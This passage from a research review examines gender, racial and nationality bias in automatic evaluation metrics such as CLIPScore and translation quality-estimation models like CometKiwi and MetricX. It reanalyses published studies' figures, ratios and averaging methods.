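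As a check, Qiu and colleagues removed 15 concepts with very uneven numbers, and the overall share fell to 50.86 per cent. Part of this fall seems to come from an arithmetic error. The new figure for activities, 53.85 per cent, equals 28 out of 52, but only 48 activities remained, which would make the share 58.3 per cent.

A more serious weakness is that the pictures of women and men are not matched. A search for "a man who is a surgeon" may return more masked faces, smaller figures or busier backgrounds than a search for "a woman who is a surgeon". Any such difference would make one group harder to recognise and produce a gap in accuracy even without a stereotype in the model. The metric's results on those pictures would still be faulty.

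The gender labels are based on clothing, hair length, mannerisms and makeup, which Qiu and colleagues say are signs of gender expression and do not reveal a person's identity. The test has only the categories "man" and "woman", so it cannot measure how CLIPScore treats non-binary people. Filtering may also have removed images of women and men whose appearance did not fit the annotators' expectations. The dataset has no labels for race, which Qiu and colleagues leave to future work.

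### Gender in later tests

No later study appears to have repeated the comparison of right and wrong captions with newer metrics. Several have tested the same kind of score in other ways, and some used better-controlled pictures.

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, kept the text fixed and changed the person in the picture. They studied models that score how well a generated image fits its prompt. One of these is CLIP, whose score rests on the same match between text and image as CLIPScore. They used sets of images that differ mainly in the person's race and gender and, for each text, fitted the equation:

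score = b0 + b1 × race + b2 × gender + b3 × (race × gender) + error

For texts that name an occupation, the gender effect b2 correlated with American employment figures. The models tended to score women's faces higher for jobs held mostly by women, and men's faces higher for jobs held mostly by men. This is better evidence of a stereotype than the word lists from PAO-EvalBias, because a general preference for one gender would shift every occupation equally and could not produce this correlation. The effect was weaker in a dataset with uniforms and realistic backgrounds, which suggests that the models rely more on gender when the image contains few other clues. The images are not perfectly matched, since some also differ in earrings, facial hair or small background details.

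In a related test, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (*From Preferences to Prejudice*, 2025) generated pictures of men and women from seven ethnic groups doing 42 activities, with 100 pictures for each combination. They scored the pictures against text that didn't mention gender, such as "An East Asian person is baking cookies". On average, CLIP scored pictures of women 0.07 standard deviations higher than pictures of men, a very small gap. HPSv2.0, a version of CLIP trained further on human preferences, scored pictures of men 0.60 standard deviations higher. CLIP's gaps could still be larger for individual activities, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

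In *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026) instead kept the picture the same and changed the caption. They tested CLIPScore, three other reference-free caption metrics (PAC-S, UMIC and FLEUR) and a judge based on the language model GPT-5. CLIPScore and PAC-S, which also uses CLIP, scored captions with male words highest, then captions with female words, then neutral ones. This is the opposite of the lean towards "woman" in PAO-EvalBias. The paper does not separate pictures of men from pictures of women, so the order could partly reflect who appears in the pictures. Whether CLIPScore favours male or female words overall seems to depend on the captions and pictures in the test.

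Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, showed six vision-language models a few example captions before asking them to describe new pictures. With eight examples, all about men, Phi-3.5-vision got the gender wrong for 2.25 per cent of women and about 0.4 per cent of men. When the examples were all about women, the rates were 0.79 per cent for women and about 2.9 per cent for men. Its average CLIPScore barely changed, from 32.00 to 31.73. Across all models and settings, the average never varied by more than 0.67 points.

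Xiang and colleagues conclude that quality metrics cannot replace a measure of gender bias. Their figures support this conclusion but are weak evidence of a fault in CLIPScore. Phi-3.5-vision's total error rate rose only from about 1.3 to 1.9 per cent between the two settings. Even if CLIPScore had given every caption with the wrong gender a zero, its average would have fallen by less than 0.2 points. Any average over thousands of mostly correct captions would hide such a small change. Xiang and colleagues also found no consistent gap between the average CLIPScores for pictures of men and of women.

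### Race, nationality and skin tone

Tests that include race give different results for CLIP. Abdel Magid and colleagues ranked matched images by score and found that CLIP generally placed Black people last. Cai and colleagues used texts such as "A person is baking cookies" and found that CLIP's preferences were almost even across seven groups. They converted the scores into shares totalling 100 per cent, so equal treatment would give each group 14.3 per cent. White people received 16.1 per cent, Black people 14.3 and Indian people 11.3. The two studies used different images and texts. A ranking also shows only the order, so a group can consistently come last because of tiny differences in score.

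Abdel Magid and colleagues found a different pattern in VQAScore, which is the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether a picture shows what the text describes. VQAScore was higher for pictures of White people than for pictures of Black people when the description was positive, and lower when it was negative, such as "dishonest".

If CLIPScore gave lower scores to pictures of Black people, a researcher using it to test a captioning system could wrongly conclude that the system describes Black people less well than White people.

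Agarwal and colleagues tested words for nationality and region, mostly on objects. For a picture of an ordinary bed, for example, they compared the captions "American bed" and "African bed" with a neutral one. The table gives the median change in score on MSCOCO pictures.

| Added word | CLIPScore | GPT-5 judge |
|---|---|---|
| American | +1.2% | +0.8% |
| European | +0.8% | +0.6% |
| Oceanian | −0.8% | −0.5% |
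| Russian | −3.5% | −2.7% |
| Arab | −3.8% | −2.8% |
| Asian | −4.0% | −3.0% |
| African | −7.0% | −5.4% |

The picture of a generic bed supports neither word. "American" may be the better guess if most of the photographs come from America or Europe, but a guess about a picture's origin should not count towards a caption's quality. Even in captions written by people, CLIPScore scored those with "African" about 5 per cent lower than copies with a neutral word in its place. This penalty is harder to defend because "African" may well have been correct in those captions. The paper does not report how many of them describe people.

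The content of a picture can have a similar effect. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) examined generated images of people doing activities such as jogging or playing soccer. CLIP, a similar model called ALIGN, and GPT-4.1 mini all gave higher scores to images with traditional clothing, even though the prompts did not mention it, and to images where the clothing was impractical for the activity. The images were not matched, so other differences may have contributed.

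Caption metrics remain untested for skin-tone bias. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) found that vision-language models attributed more negative traits to people with darker skin, but it asked the models questions rather than having them score captions.

Published studies also appear not to have tested whether a caption metric chooses the right description equally often for people of different races. Captions seldom mention race, so swapping the word for the group, as PAO-EvalBias does, would produce unnatural sentences. A test could instead swap the occupation and count how often CLIPScore scores "a person who is a doctor" higher than "a person who is a nurse" for matched pictures of Black and White doctors.

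## Why was reference-free quality estimation left untested until 2024?

When Zaranis and colleagues released their gender tests of quality estimation (QE) for translation in October 2024, they wrote that no earlier study had targeted QE metrics or reference-free metrics for generated text. The claim about reference-free metrics is too broad, because Qiu and colleagues had tested CLIPScore, which needs no reference, in 2023, as Zaranis and colleagues mention in the same paragraph. The gap was in metrics that compare one text with another, such as a translation with its source. Even there, Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022) had compared some QE scores by gender in *ACES*, although this was not their main interest.

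PRISM had a quality estimation version in 2020, and at least nine reference-free metrics entered WMT's 2022 contest. A lack of metrics therefore does not explain why they went untested for social bias until 2024.

### English sentences without a source

The two 2022 studies of bias in text metrics each explain their choice of metrics. *BERTScore is Unfair* says in a footnote that it left out COMET, a translation metric that reads the source as well as the reference, because its data had no source sentences. Without them, it could not have tested any QE metric either. Gao and Wan chose metrics that compare a candidate with a reference because these were the most numerous and were widely used. To test a reference-free caption metric, they would also have needed a new picture for every gender-swapped caption.

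The other reasons are inferences. English pronoun pairs cannot test QE by themselves, because QE scores a translation against its source and the pairs have no source. If English is the source, the target language has to mark gender, and switching the gender often means changing several words. "The nurse was tired" becomes "L'infermiera era stanca" or "L'infermiere era stanco" in Italian, with different endings on both the noun and the adjective. A missed ending would make one version ungrammatical, and a lower score for it would then be correct, so someone who knows the language has to write or check every pair.

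The lack of suitable data only partly explains the delay. Zaranis and colleagues compared feminine and masculine translations using MT-GenEval and GATE, two datasets of pairs written by professional translators. These date from 2022 and 2023, too late to be much help to the first studies of metrics. But researchers could have made pairs from Turkish, which uses one pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she", by matching a Turkish source with two English translations that differ only in the pronoun. MT-GenEval was also about two years old by the time Zaranis and colleagues applied it to quality estimation.

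### WinoMT and the systems it tests

Research on gender in machine translation was well under way by then, but it examined translation systems, not the metrics that score them. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced the best-known test, WinoMT, which combines WinoBias with a similar dataset called Winogender. WinoMT has 3,888 English sentences, of which 1,826 are about a man, 1,822 about a woman and 240 about a person of unstated gender. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", the pronoun shows that the doctor is a woman, so a Spanish translation needs "la doctora".

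A system translates all the sentences. An alignment program then finds the words that correspond to "the doctor", and language software identifies their grammatical gender. The main result is the share of translations that keep the person's gender. When native speakers checked samples from every system and language, they agreed with the automatic result in 87 per cent of cases on average, and with each other in 90 per cent.

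Google Translate kept the right gender in 53.1 per cent of sentences in Spanish and 39.6 per cent in Italian. The highest accuracy of any system was Microsoft's 74.1 per cent in German. All six systems did better when the person's gender matched the stereotype of the job. When Stanovsky and colleagues put "pretty" before the women's occupations and "handsome" before the men's, Google's accuracy in Spanish rose to 63.5 per cent. The pronoun already indicated the person's gender, so the system was relying partly on associations between words.

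This procedure uses no metric. WinoMT has no human translations, so researchers cannot compute BLEU on it, as *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) points out. A QE metric doesn't need human translations, so researchers could have scored the systems' translations with one and checked, separately for women and men, whether those with the wrong gender scored lower. The comparison would have been rough, since the translations differ in more than gender, but it was possible from 2019.

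Amrhein and colleagues turned WinoMT into a test of metrics. They shortened its sentences until nothing revealed the gender, as in "The manager fired the baker", and added "female" or "male" before an occupation. They used Google Translate to translate the sentences into German, French or Italian, then removed the foreign words for "female" and "male" so that only grammar showed the gender, as in German "die Bäckerin" for a female baker. With this sentence as the source, the metric had to score a translation with "the female baker" above one with "the male baker".

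The table gives the share of right choices for each of the seven reference-free metrics in this comparison. The percentages are converted from the published correlations, which equal the share of right choices minus the share of wrong ones, with ties counted as wrong.

| Metric | Woman, "male" job | Woman, "female" job | Man, "female" job | Man, "male" job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | 98% | 99% | 90% | 97% |
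| UniTE-src | 99% | 99% | 59% | 87% |
| Cross-QE | 99% | 100% | 33% | 68% |
| HWTSC-Teacher-Sim | 96% | 89% | 36% | 32% |
| COMET-QE | 73% | 94% | 7% | 31% |
| MS-COMET-QE-22 | 40% | 66% | 62% | 85% |
| KG-BERTScore | 82% | 65% | 98% | 84% |

Five of the metrics favour "female" and two favour "male". COMET-QE chose "male" for only 7 per cent of the men in jobs classed as female in the dataset, even though the source gave their gender. Five metrics also did better when the gender fitted the stereotype. Amrhein and colleagues noted the gender bias of several metrics but did not pursue it; they were studying how much metrics use the source.

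The test also can't show how metrics treat ambiguous sources, because every source reveals the person's gender. It adds an adjective to mark gender, which English writers tend to do when the gender is unexpected, so "male nurse" is a more familiar phrase than "female nurse". This may be why KG-BERTScore and HWTSC-Teacher-Sim did better on people who broke the stereotype.

### Metrics that ignore the source

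Before 2024, researchers who wrote about "bias" in QE usually meant partial-input bias, a fault unrelated to social groups. A QE metric should judge whether a translation preserves the meaning of its source, so it needs both texts. *Are we Estimating or Guesstimating Translation Quality?* (Sun, Guzmán and Specia, 2020) showed that QE models could often predict the human rating from the translation alone. A model with this fault gives a fluent translation a high score even if its meaning differs from the source.

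Behnke, Fomicheva and Specia (2022), in *Bias Mitigation in Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, tested for it by training a leading QE model, MonoTransQuest, on both the source and the translation and then hiding one of them. For English to German, the model's correlation with human ratings was 0.37 with both sentences and 0.42 with the translation alone. For English to Chinese, hiding the source lowered the correlation only from 0.42 to 0.37. The Romanian–English model depended much more on having both sentences. Its data contained many fluent translations with the wrong meaning, which a model can detect only by comparing them with the source. Translations into German and Chinese were mostly good, so Behnke and colleagues suggest that the translation alone may have been enough for a decent prediction.

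Their most successful remedy trained the model on a second task, telling real translation pairs from pairs with shuffled sentences, which it cannot do from one sentence alone. For English to German, this lowered the correlation to −0.08 when the source was hidden and raised it to 0.42 when the model saw both sentences. Penalizing the model directly for predicting ratings from the translation alone worked less well and lowered the correlation with both sentences visible to 0.21. The penalty probably also discarded some useful evidence of quality in the translation itself, such as its grammar.

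A metric that ignores the source will also make mistakes about gender. Suppose it scores the masculine translation higher in a share m of all minimal pairs, without ties. It makes the same choice whether the source is about a woman or a man, so when the source specifies the gender:

error rate on feminine sources = m

error rate on masculine sources = 1 − m

error-rate ratio = m / (1 − m)

With equal numbers of feminine and masculine sources, the total error rate is always 50 per cent. If m is 0.6, the ratio is 1.5. If m is 0.5, the ratio is 1, which indicates parity, even though the metric is still wrong half the time.

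Making a metric use the source could therefore reduce its errors when the source states the gender, but not when the source is ambiguous. A metric could make full use of "The nurse was tired" and still favour the masculine Italian form "infermiere". The shuffling remedy may not help much even when the source states the gender, because a shuffled sentence is usually about another subject and the model can detect it without using gender.

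Researchers still mix up the two meanings of "bias". *FairQE* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Behnke and colleagues as one of the few attempts to reduce gender bias in QE, although that work dealt with partial input. Other studies use the word for other non-social faults. *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (2022) argues that reference-free metrics are biased towards the output of their underlying models, and *Penalizing Length* (2025) examines how text length affects CometKiwi and three other QE metrics. The number of papers on "bias" in reference-free metrics may have made it easy to assume that someone had already covered social bias.

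### Shortcuts in reference-free evaluation

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, found a related fault in metrics for summaries and dialogue. They call a feature of a text a spurious correlate if it correlates with human ratings in the usual evaluation data but not in a carefully constructed test set. A metric is spuriously correlated with that feature if, on the test set, its scores still correlate with the feature but no longer with human ratings.

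For summaries, the feature was density, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from the article. Copying makes a summary more likely to be faithful, but density cannot separate a faithful summary from an unfaithful one that copies just as much. Durmus and colleagues tested two metrics, FactCC and DAE, that other researchers had trained to detect unfaithful summaries:

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with density |
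|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| DAE | 0.38 | 0.76 |

The system rankings are stronger evidence that the metrics rely on copying than these correlations are, since density and faithfulness are themselves related. Across 16 summarization systems, DAE put 80 per cent of pairs in the same order as people did, and density did so for 81 per cent. Among systems that copied little and were still faithful, DAE fell to 38 per cent and density to 40, both below chance. Durmus and colleagues then trained a metric whose internal representation could not easily predict density. It ordered 59 per cent of these harder pairs correctly and 85 per cent of all pairs.

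Gender could be a spurious correlate in the same sense. If masculine forms go with higher ratings in a metric's training data, the metric could learn to treat a masculine ending as a sign of quality, which would improve its agreement with raters on similar data. In minimal pairs whose translations are equally good, the ending carries no information about quality, but the metric would still score the masculine version higher. Such pairs are the kind of test set that Durmus and colleagues' definition requires.

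The earlier studies looked at word overlap, length and perplexity (how surprising a language model finds the text), which a program can compute for any text in an existing dataset. Testing for gender bias requires pairs of texts built for the purpose, which may be why it came later. In 2022, Gao and Wan noted that this work was not about social biases.

### Agreement with raters

Developers had little reason to look for gender bias because they judged metrics by their agreement with human ratings, which cannot expose a fault that the raters share. Behnke and colleagues documented one such fault, the overrating of grammatical translations that do not preserve the meaning of the source. One of the researchers, a native German speaker, found 145 of these among 1,000 English–German test translations. Raters were instructed to score such translations below 70, but they scored more than half of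 the 145 above 70. A metric that overrates the same translations agrees more closely with the raters.

It is only a conjecture that raters also prefer masculine forms, since the evidence from Behnke and colleagues concerns fluency, not gender. Zaranis and colleagues ask developers to look beyond how well metrics agree with people and build test sets that can expose undue preferences.

Methods for testing quality estimation (QE) models without human raters existed before 2024. *Pushing the Right Buttons* (Kanojia, Fomicheva and colleagues, 2021) compared how QE models reacted to edits that preserved a translation's meaning and edits that altered it. Models that agreed well with human judgments still missed certain kinds of meaning error. The same method can test for gender bias if the edit changes a person's gender in the translation where the source leaves it ambiguous.

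## What do gender tests of translation quality estimation show?

When an English sentence does not give a person's gender, most quality estimation (QE) metrics score a masculine translation higher than an equally good feminine one. Zaranis and colleagues found this in eight target languages, and later tests of newer metrics support the finding. Zaranis and colleagues also report that metrics make more mistakes about women than about men when the text does give the gender. That result is less certain because it varies with where the gender appears in the text and how one averages results across languages.

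### Matched translations in eight languages

Italian has grammatical gender, so the English word "academic" becomes "accademico" for a man and "accademica" for a woman. A gender-neutral translation has to avoid the noun, for example by saying that the person worked in academia.

Zaranis and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence about an economist and academic named Tymoshenko. The sentence does not give Tymoshenko's gender, and the metric xCOMET XL scored the masculine Italian version above the feminine one. It still scored the masculine version higher when the researchers added the preceding sentence, which makes the gender clear.

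Their material comes from three datasets by other researchers:

| Dataset | English sources | Target languages | Translations compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-GenEval, contextual part | Wikipedia sentences that leave the gender open, each with a preceding sentence that gives it | Arabic, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish | masculine and feminine |
| MT-GenEval, counterfactual part | Wikipedia sentences in a masculine and a feminine version | the same eight | masculine and feminine |
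| GATE | sentences that linguists wrote to cover varied constructions | French, Italian, Spanish | masculine and feminine |
| mGeNTE | sentences that leave the gender open | German, Italian, Spanish | neutral and gendered |

Professional translators produced the translations, and the masculine and feminine versions differ only in gender. Zaranis and colleagues dropped the preceding sentences from the contextual part of MT-GenEval to make the person's gender ambiguous, but a first name left in a sentence could still hint at it.

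The study tested 11 metrics. Seven are trained QE models: CometKiwi 22, its larger successors CometKiwi 23 XL and XXL, xCOMET XL and XXL, and Google's MetricX 23 L and XL. The other four are general-purpose language models (Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o). These were given GEMBA, a standard prompt that asks for a score from 0 ("no meaning preserved") to 100 ("perfect meaning and grammar").

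### When the source leaves the gender open

For ambiguous sources, the measure is the average over all sentences of:

feminine-to-masculine ratio = score of the feminine translation / score of the masculine translation

A fair metric would have a ratio of 1. On MT-GenEval, most metrics had ratios significantly below 1 in most languages. The only exception among the trained metrics was MetricX 23 in German, where neither model size showed a significant difference. Results on GATE were similar.

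Zaranis and colleagues present most of these ratios in charts. Jang and colleagues give exact figures for five metrics, which they measured as baselines for FairQE, their method of reducing the bias. MetricX 24 is the successor to MetricX 23. GEMBA-MQM prompts a language model, here GPT-4.1-mini, to analyse a translation's errors.

| Metric | Spanish | French | Italian | Arabic | German | Hindi |
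|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 | 0.983 | 0.978 | 0.979 | 0.985 | 0.994 | 0.991 |
| CometKiwi 23 XL | 0.940 | 0.903 | 0.926 | 0.984 | 0.991 | 0.984 |
| MetricX 24 L | 0.980 | 0.971 | 0.978 | 0.962 | 0.991 | 0.995 |
| MetricX 24 XL | 0.980 | 0.970 | 0.982 | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.974 | 0.966 | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.975 | 0.974 |

All 30 ratios are below 1, which is better evidence of a masculine preference than any single ratio, because the metrics were trained differently and the sentences come from two datasets. The Spanish, French and Italian ratios come from GATE and the others from MT-GenEval, so the larger gaps in the Romance languages may be due to either the language or the dataset.

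MetricX 24 XL is almost at parity in German and Hindi but not in French. Zaranis and colleagues suggest that the gaps they saw in MetricX 23 were small because its training included artificial examples that gave human reference translations a perfect score. The metric may therefore respond more to whether a text looks like a reference than to a changed word ending. If so, a small gap does not mean that the metric treats the two genders fairly on both purpose-built pairs and ordinary machine translations.

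The preference for masculine forms may well come from convention, because Italian and several of the other languages traditionally use the masculine for a person of unknown gender. That convention does little to justify the preference on MT-GenEval, where every sentence is about a particular person whose gender is given in the sentence before. A translator who sees only the one sentence has no reason to think that "accademica" is wrong.

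These averages also cover all kinds of people and activities, so they show a general preference for masculine forms and not stereotypes about occupations.

### Scores for gender-neutral translations

For mGeNTE, Zaranis and colleagues divide the neutral translation's score by the gendered translation's. They argue that the ratio should ideally be above 1, because the neutral translation adds no information to the source, and treat 1 as the minimum acceptable value. All the metrics they tested except MetricX 23 and Mistral 7B scored the gendered translation significantly higher. The gap was widest in Spanish and grew with the size of the CometKiwi model.

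Jang and colleagues found ratios below 1 for MetricX 24 too:

| Metric | German | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 | 0.974 | 0.969 | 0.969 |
| CometKiwi 23 XL | 0.964 | 0.951 | 0.944 |
| MetricX 24 L | 0.992 | 0.981 | 0.974 |
| MetricX 24 XL | 0.988 | 0.976 | 0.971 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.982 | 0.980 | 0.980 |

In German, CometKiwi 22 lowers its score more for a neutral translation (2.6 per cent) than for a feminine one (0.6 per cent), but the two figures come from different sentences.

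The evidence is weaker for neutral forms than for feminine ones. Replacing "accademico" with "accademica" changes one letter, but a neutral version may need a different construction, so the pair is no longer minimal, as Zaranis and colleagues acknowledge. A metric could score the neutral version lower because it is longer, less literal or less common, and a human rater might sometimes do the same. An equally large rewording that keeps the gender would be a useful control here too.

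### When the sentence states the gender

The counterfactual part of MT-GenEval contains sentences such as "In her thirties, Tymoshenko has worked as a practicing economist and academic", for which only the feminine translation is correct. Ties again count as errors, and an error-rate ratio above 1 means the error rate is higher on feminine sources.

Zaranis and colleagues ran this test on the human translations and, for the trained metrics, also on Google Translate output. For the machine translations, they kept only pairs in which both versions had the right gender and had BLEU scores in the same quality band, which left 1,178 of 2,400 pairs.

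| Metric | Human translations: total errors | Error-rate ratio | Google translations: total errors | Error-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 | 11% | 1.70 | 13% | 1.34 |
| CometKiwi 23 XL | 9% | 1.18 | 11% | 1.60 |
| CometKiwi 23 XXL | 7% | 0.87 | 9% | 1.62 |
| xCOMET XL | 10% | 1.81 | 12% | 1.96 |
| xCOMET XXL | 8% | 1.32 | 10% | 1.23 |
| MetricX 23 L | 31% | 1.25 | 34% | 1.17 |
| MetricX 23 XL | 12% | 1.19 | 14% | 1.33 |
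| Llama 3.1 70B | 31% | 1.16 | – | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28% | 1.36 | – | – |
| Mistral 7B | 74% | 1.13 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 1.15 | – | – |

With human translations, 10 of the 11 ratios are above 1, ranging from 1.13 for Mistral 7B to 1.81 for xCOMET XL. The exception is CometKiwi 23 XXL, whose ratio of 0.87 means it made more errors on masculine sources on average. Zaranis and colleagues still count it as biased in two of the eight languages.

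Each ratio is the mean of eight ratios, one per language, and some of these are based on very few errors. For example, CometKiwi 23 XXL has a German ratio of 0.286, or about 2/7. With 300 sentence pairs per language, that could mean two errors on feminine sources and seven on masculine ones.

Averaging ratios also pushes the result upwards. If a metric makes twice as many errors on feminine sources in one language and half as many in another, the average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, which looks like a bias against women. The geometric mean of the two is 1. Using the geometric mean lowers the ratio for CometKiwi 23 XL from 1.18 to 1.08, and for xCOMET XL from 1.81 to 1.68. The high ratios remain high, but those just above 1 are weak evidence of bias.

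Equal weighting also hides differences in error rates between languages. On the same part of MT-GenEval, Jang and colleagues report that CometKiwi 22 chose the right form in 99.2 per cent of cases in German, 95.0 in Arabic and only 55.3 in Hindi. Hindi uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so the gender may appear only in a verb or adjective ending, which could make the choice harder. Hindi's error rate of 45 per cent accounts for about half of the metric's average of 11 per cent over eight languages. Yet Hindi's ratio of 0.68 counts no more towards the average ratio of 1.70 than German's ratio of 2.5, although German has hardly any errors. Adding up the errors from all eight languages before dividing would, by a rough estimate from the two papers, give CometKiwi 22 a ratio close to 1.

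Metrics give nearly equal scores to feminine and masculine translations when each has the right gender. Zaranis and colleagues divided the score of each correct feminine translation, paired with its feminine source, by the score of its masculine counterpart. The average ratios ranged from 0.988 for xCOMET XL to 1.003 for CometKiwi 23 XXL. A clear "she" or "her" in the source sentence therefore removes most of the penalty for feminine forms.

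### When the gender is in the sentence before

In ordinary documents, a person's gender is often clear only from an earlier sentence. QE metrics usually score one sentence at a time, so Zaranis and colleagues placed the preceding sentence before both the source and the translation. In one version, they left it in English on both sides. In the other, they used NLLB, an open translation model, to translate the copy placed before the translation. The table shows the error rates without context and with this translated context.

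| Metric | All sources | Masculine sources | Feminine sources | Error-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 | 28% → 19% | 32% → 10% | 25% → 28% | 0.84 → 6.68 |
| CometKiwi 23 XL | 28% → 17% | 30% → 9% | 26% → 24% | 0.92 → 5.09 |
| CometKiwi 23 XXL | 14% → 14% | 9% → 8% | 19% → 19% | 2.20 → 4.85 |
| xCOMET XL | 29% → 24% | 11% → 9% | 45% → 37% | 4.53 → 7.03 |
| xCOMET XXL | 20% → 20% | 7% → 9% | 32% → 30% | 4.97 → 5.47 |
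| MetricX 23 L | 39% → 34% | 46% → 28% | 33% → 39% | 0.73 → 1.53 |
| MetricX 23 XL | 22% → 28% | 17% → 24% | 26% → 32% | 1.54 → 1.60 |

Translating the context lowers the total error rate of four metrics, mostly because they make fewer errors on masculine sources. CometKiwi 22 makes a third as many errors on masculine sources as before, but slightly more on feminine ones. The total error rate of MetricX 23 XL rises, probably because ties count as errors and it now gives both translations the same score in 11.3 per cent of cases, up from 0.2 per cent.

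The ratio of 6.68 for CometKiwi 22 overstates the typical disparity. The metric's average error rates are 28 per cent for feminine sources and 10 per cent for masculine ones, which gives a ratio of 2.8. The 6.68 is a mean of the ratios for each language, which range from 0.81 in Arabic to 10.82 in Russian and become very large where the metric makes almost no errors on masculine sources.

Zaranis and colleagues conclude that translated context worsens the disparity for every metric, but this depends on the averaging method. When the average error rates are divided, the ratio falls from about 4.6 to 3.3 for xCOMET XXL and from about 1.5 to 1.3 for MetricX 23 XL. CometKiwi 23 XXL's error rates barely change, although its published ratio more than doubles. For CometKiwi 22, CometKiwi 23 XL and MetricX 23 L, the disparity grows under either calculation.

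The share of masculine choices is easier to interpret. With equal numbers of feminine and masculine sources, and leaving ties aside:

share of masculine choices = ½ × (error rate on feminine sources + 1 − error rate on masculine sources)

A perfect metric would choose the masculine form half the time. CometKiwi 22 chooses it in about 47 per cent of cases when the context is in English and 59 per cent when the context is translated. xCOMET XL chooses it in 67 and 64 per cent of cases respectively, so it leans strongly towards the masculine even when the context is in English.

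Zaranis and colleagues suspect that the translated context contains masculine forms, which make the masculine translation look more consistent. Using Google Translate instead of NLLB gave similar trends. Another possibility is that the English text disrupted the CometKiwi models, and their usual preference returned once it was removed. Testing with human translations of the preceding sentences, with the correct gender throughout, would distinguish between these explanations and show how the metrics behave with the context a real document provides.

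### Why ties make language models look fair

Mistral 7B had an average feminine-to-masculine ratio of 0.9961 on ambiguous sources, among the closest to parity. When the preceding sentence gave the gender, its error-rate ratio was 1.22, the lowest of the four prompted models. But in that test it gave the right and the wrong translation the same score 85 per cent of the time. Zaranis and colleagues attribute this to coarse scoring, since the prompted models mostly gave scores of 85, 90, 95 or 100. Changing a word's gender ending seldom changes the score by that much.

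Counting ties as errors raises the error rates for both genders, which moves their ratio closer to 1. Comparing how often each model scored the right form higher gives a very different result. The two middle columns below show these rates, calculated as 100 per cent minus the published error rates.

| Model | Ties | Right on masculine sources | Right on feminine sources | Published error-rate ratio |
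|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 85% | 21% | 4% | 1.22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55% | 62% | 19% | 2.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50% | 69% | 19% | 2.71 |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 76% | 39% | 2.64 |

Mistral 7B is right about five times as often on masculine sources as on feminine ones. This is the largest relative difference in accuracy of the four, although Mistral 7B has the lowest error-rate ratio. Disparities are hard to see in error-rate ratios when errors are very common, and in accuracy ratios when errors are rare.

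Ties also shrink the gap on ambiguous sources. If Mistral 7B tied in 85 per cent of those pairs too, an overall gap of 0.4 per cent would mean an average gap of 2.6 per cent in the pairs it scored differently.

GEMBA-MQM's results support the view that the scoring method produces near-parity. It prompts a language model for an error analysis, and its ratios in Jang and colleagues' test are between 0.966 and 0.975, further from parity than CometKiwi 22's in every language. It also uses a different language model, so the prompt may not be the only cause. When the sentence stated the gender, GEMBA-MQM chose the right form in 94.0 per cent of German cases, 88.5 per cent of Arabic and 72.0 per cent of Hindi. CometKiwi 22 did better in German and Arabic but much worse in Hindi.

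### The largest CometKiwi model

On ambiguous sources, the masculine preference grows with each step in size from CometKiwi 22 to CometKiwi 23 XXL. Zaranis and colleagues still recommend CometKiwi 23 XXL as one of the better compromises. They describe it as Pareto-optimal in both the ambiguous and the unambiguous tests, meaning that no other metric beats it on total error rate or distance from parity without doing worse on the other.

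CometKiwi 23 XXL's place on the list of recommended metrics does not show that its masculine preference is small. The metric with the lowest error rate is always Pareto-optimal, however far it is from parity, because no other metric can match its error rate. CometKiwi 23 XXL has the lowest error rate both when the sentence itself gives the gender (7 per cent) and when the preceding sentence does (14 per cent).

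The two findings are compatible because they concern different abilities. A metric that is sensitive to gendered endings can favour the feminine translation when the source contains "she", but if it has learned a masculine default, it will favour the masculine translation when the source gives no such cue. CometKiwi 23 XXL fits this description. Greater sensitivity need not come with a masculine preference, though. MetricX 23 XL had one of the smallest gaps on ambiguous sources and erred in only 12 per cent of cases when the sentence stated the gender.

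CometKiwi 23 XXL's advantage on the second criterion also depends on the test. Its error-rate ratio was 0.87 on human translations but rose to 1.62 on Google's translations, and to 2.20 when the gender was in the preceding English sentence. Its low overall error rate is a good reason to use it, but one test with a low ratio is not enough to call it fair. For text that often leaves gender open, these results favour MetricX 23 XL.

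### Occupations and the GAMBIT+ test

MT-GenEval has only a few hundred sentences per language, too few to study individual occupations. Filandrianos, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues built a much larger set, GAMBIT+, for WMT's 2025 contest between evaluation metrics. It extends GAMBIT, a collection of English texts whose occupational terms don't specify gender. *Assumed Identities* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) had used GAMBIT to study translation systems.

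*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and results. The source texts are in English, Turkish and Finnish, and the translations are in Arabic, Czech, French, Greek, Icelandic, Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Serbian, Spanish and Ukrainian, which makes 33 language pairs. Each language pair has more than 8,500 source texts, each with a masculine and a feminine translation that differ only in the occupation's gender and the words that agree with it. The occupations follow ISCO-08, an international classification that covers the full range of jobs.

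Finnish, like Turkish, has a single word for "he" and "she", so a longer text about a nurse can use pronouns without revealing the nurse's gender.

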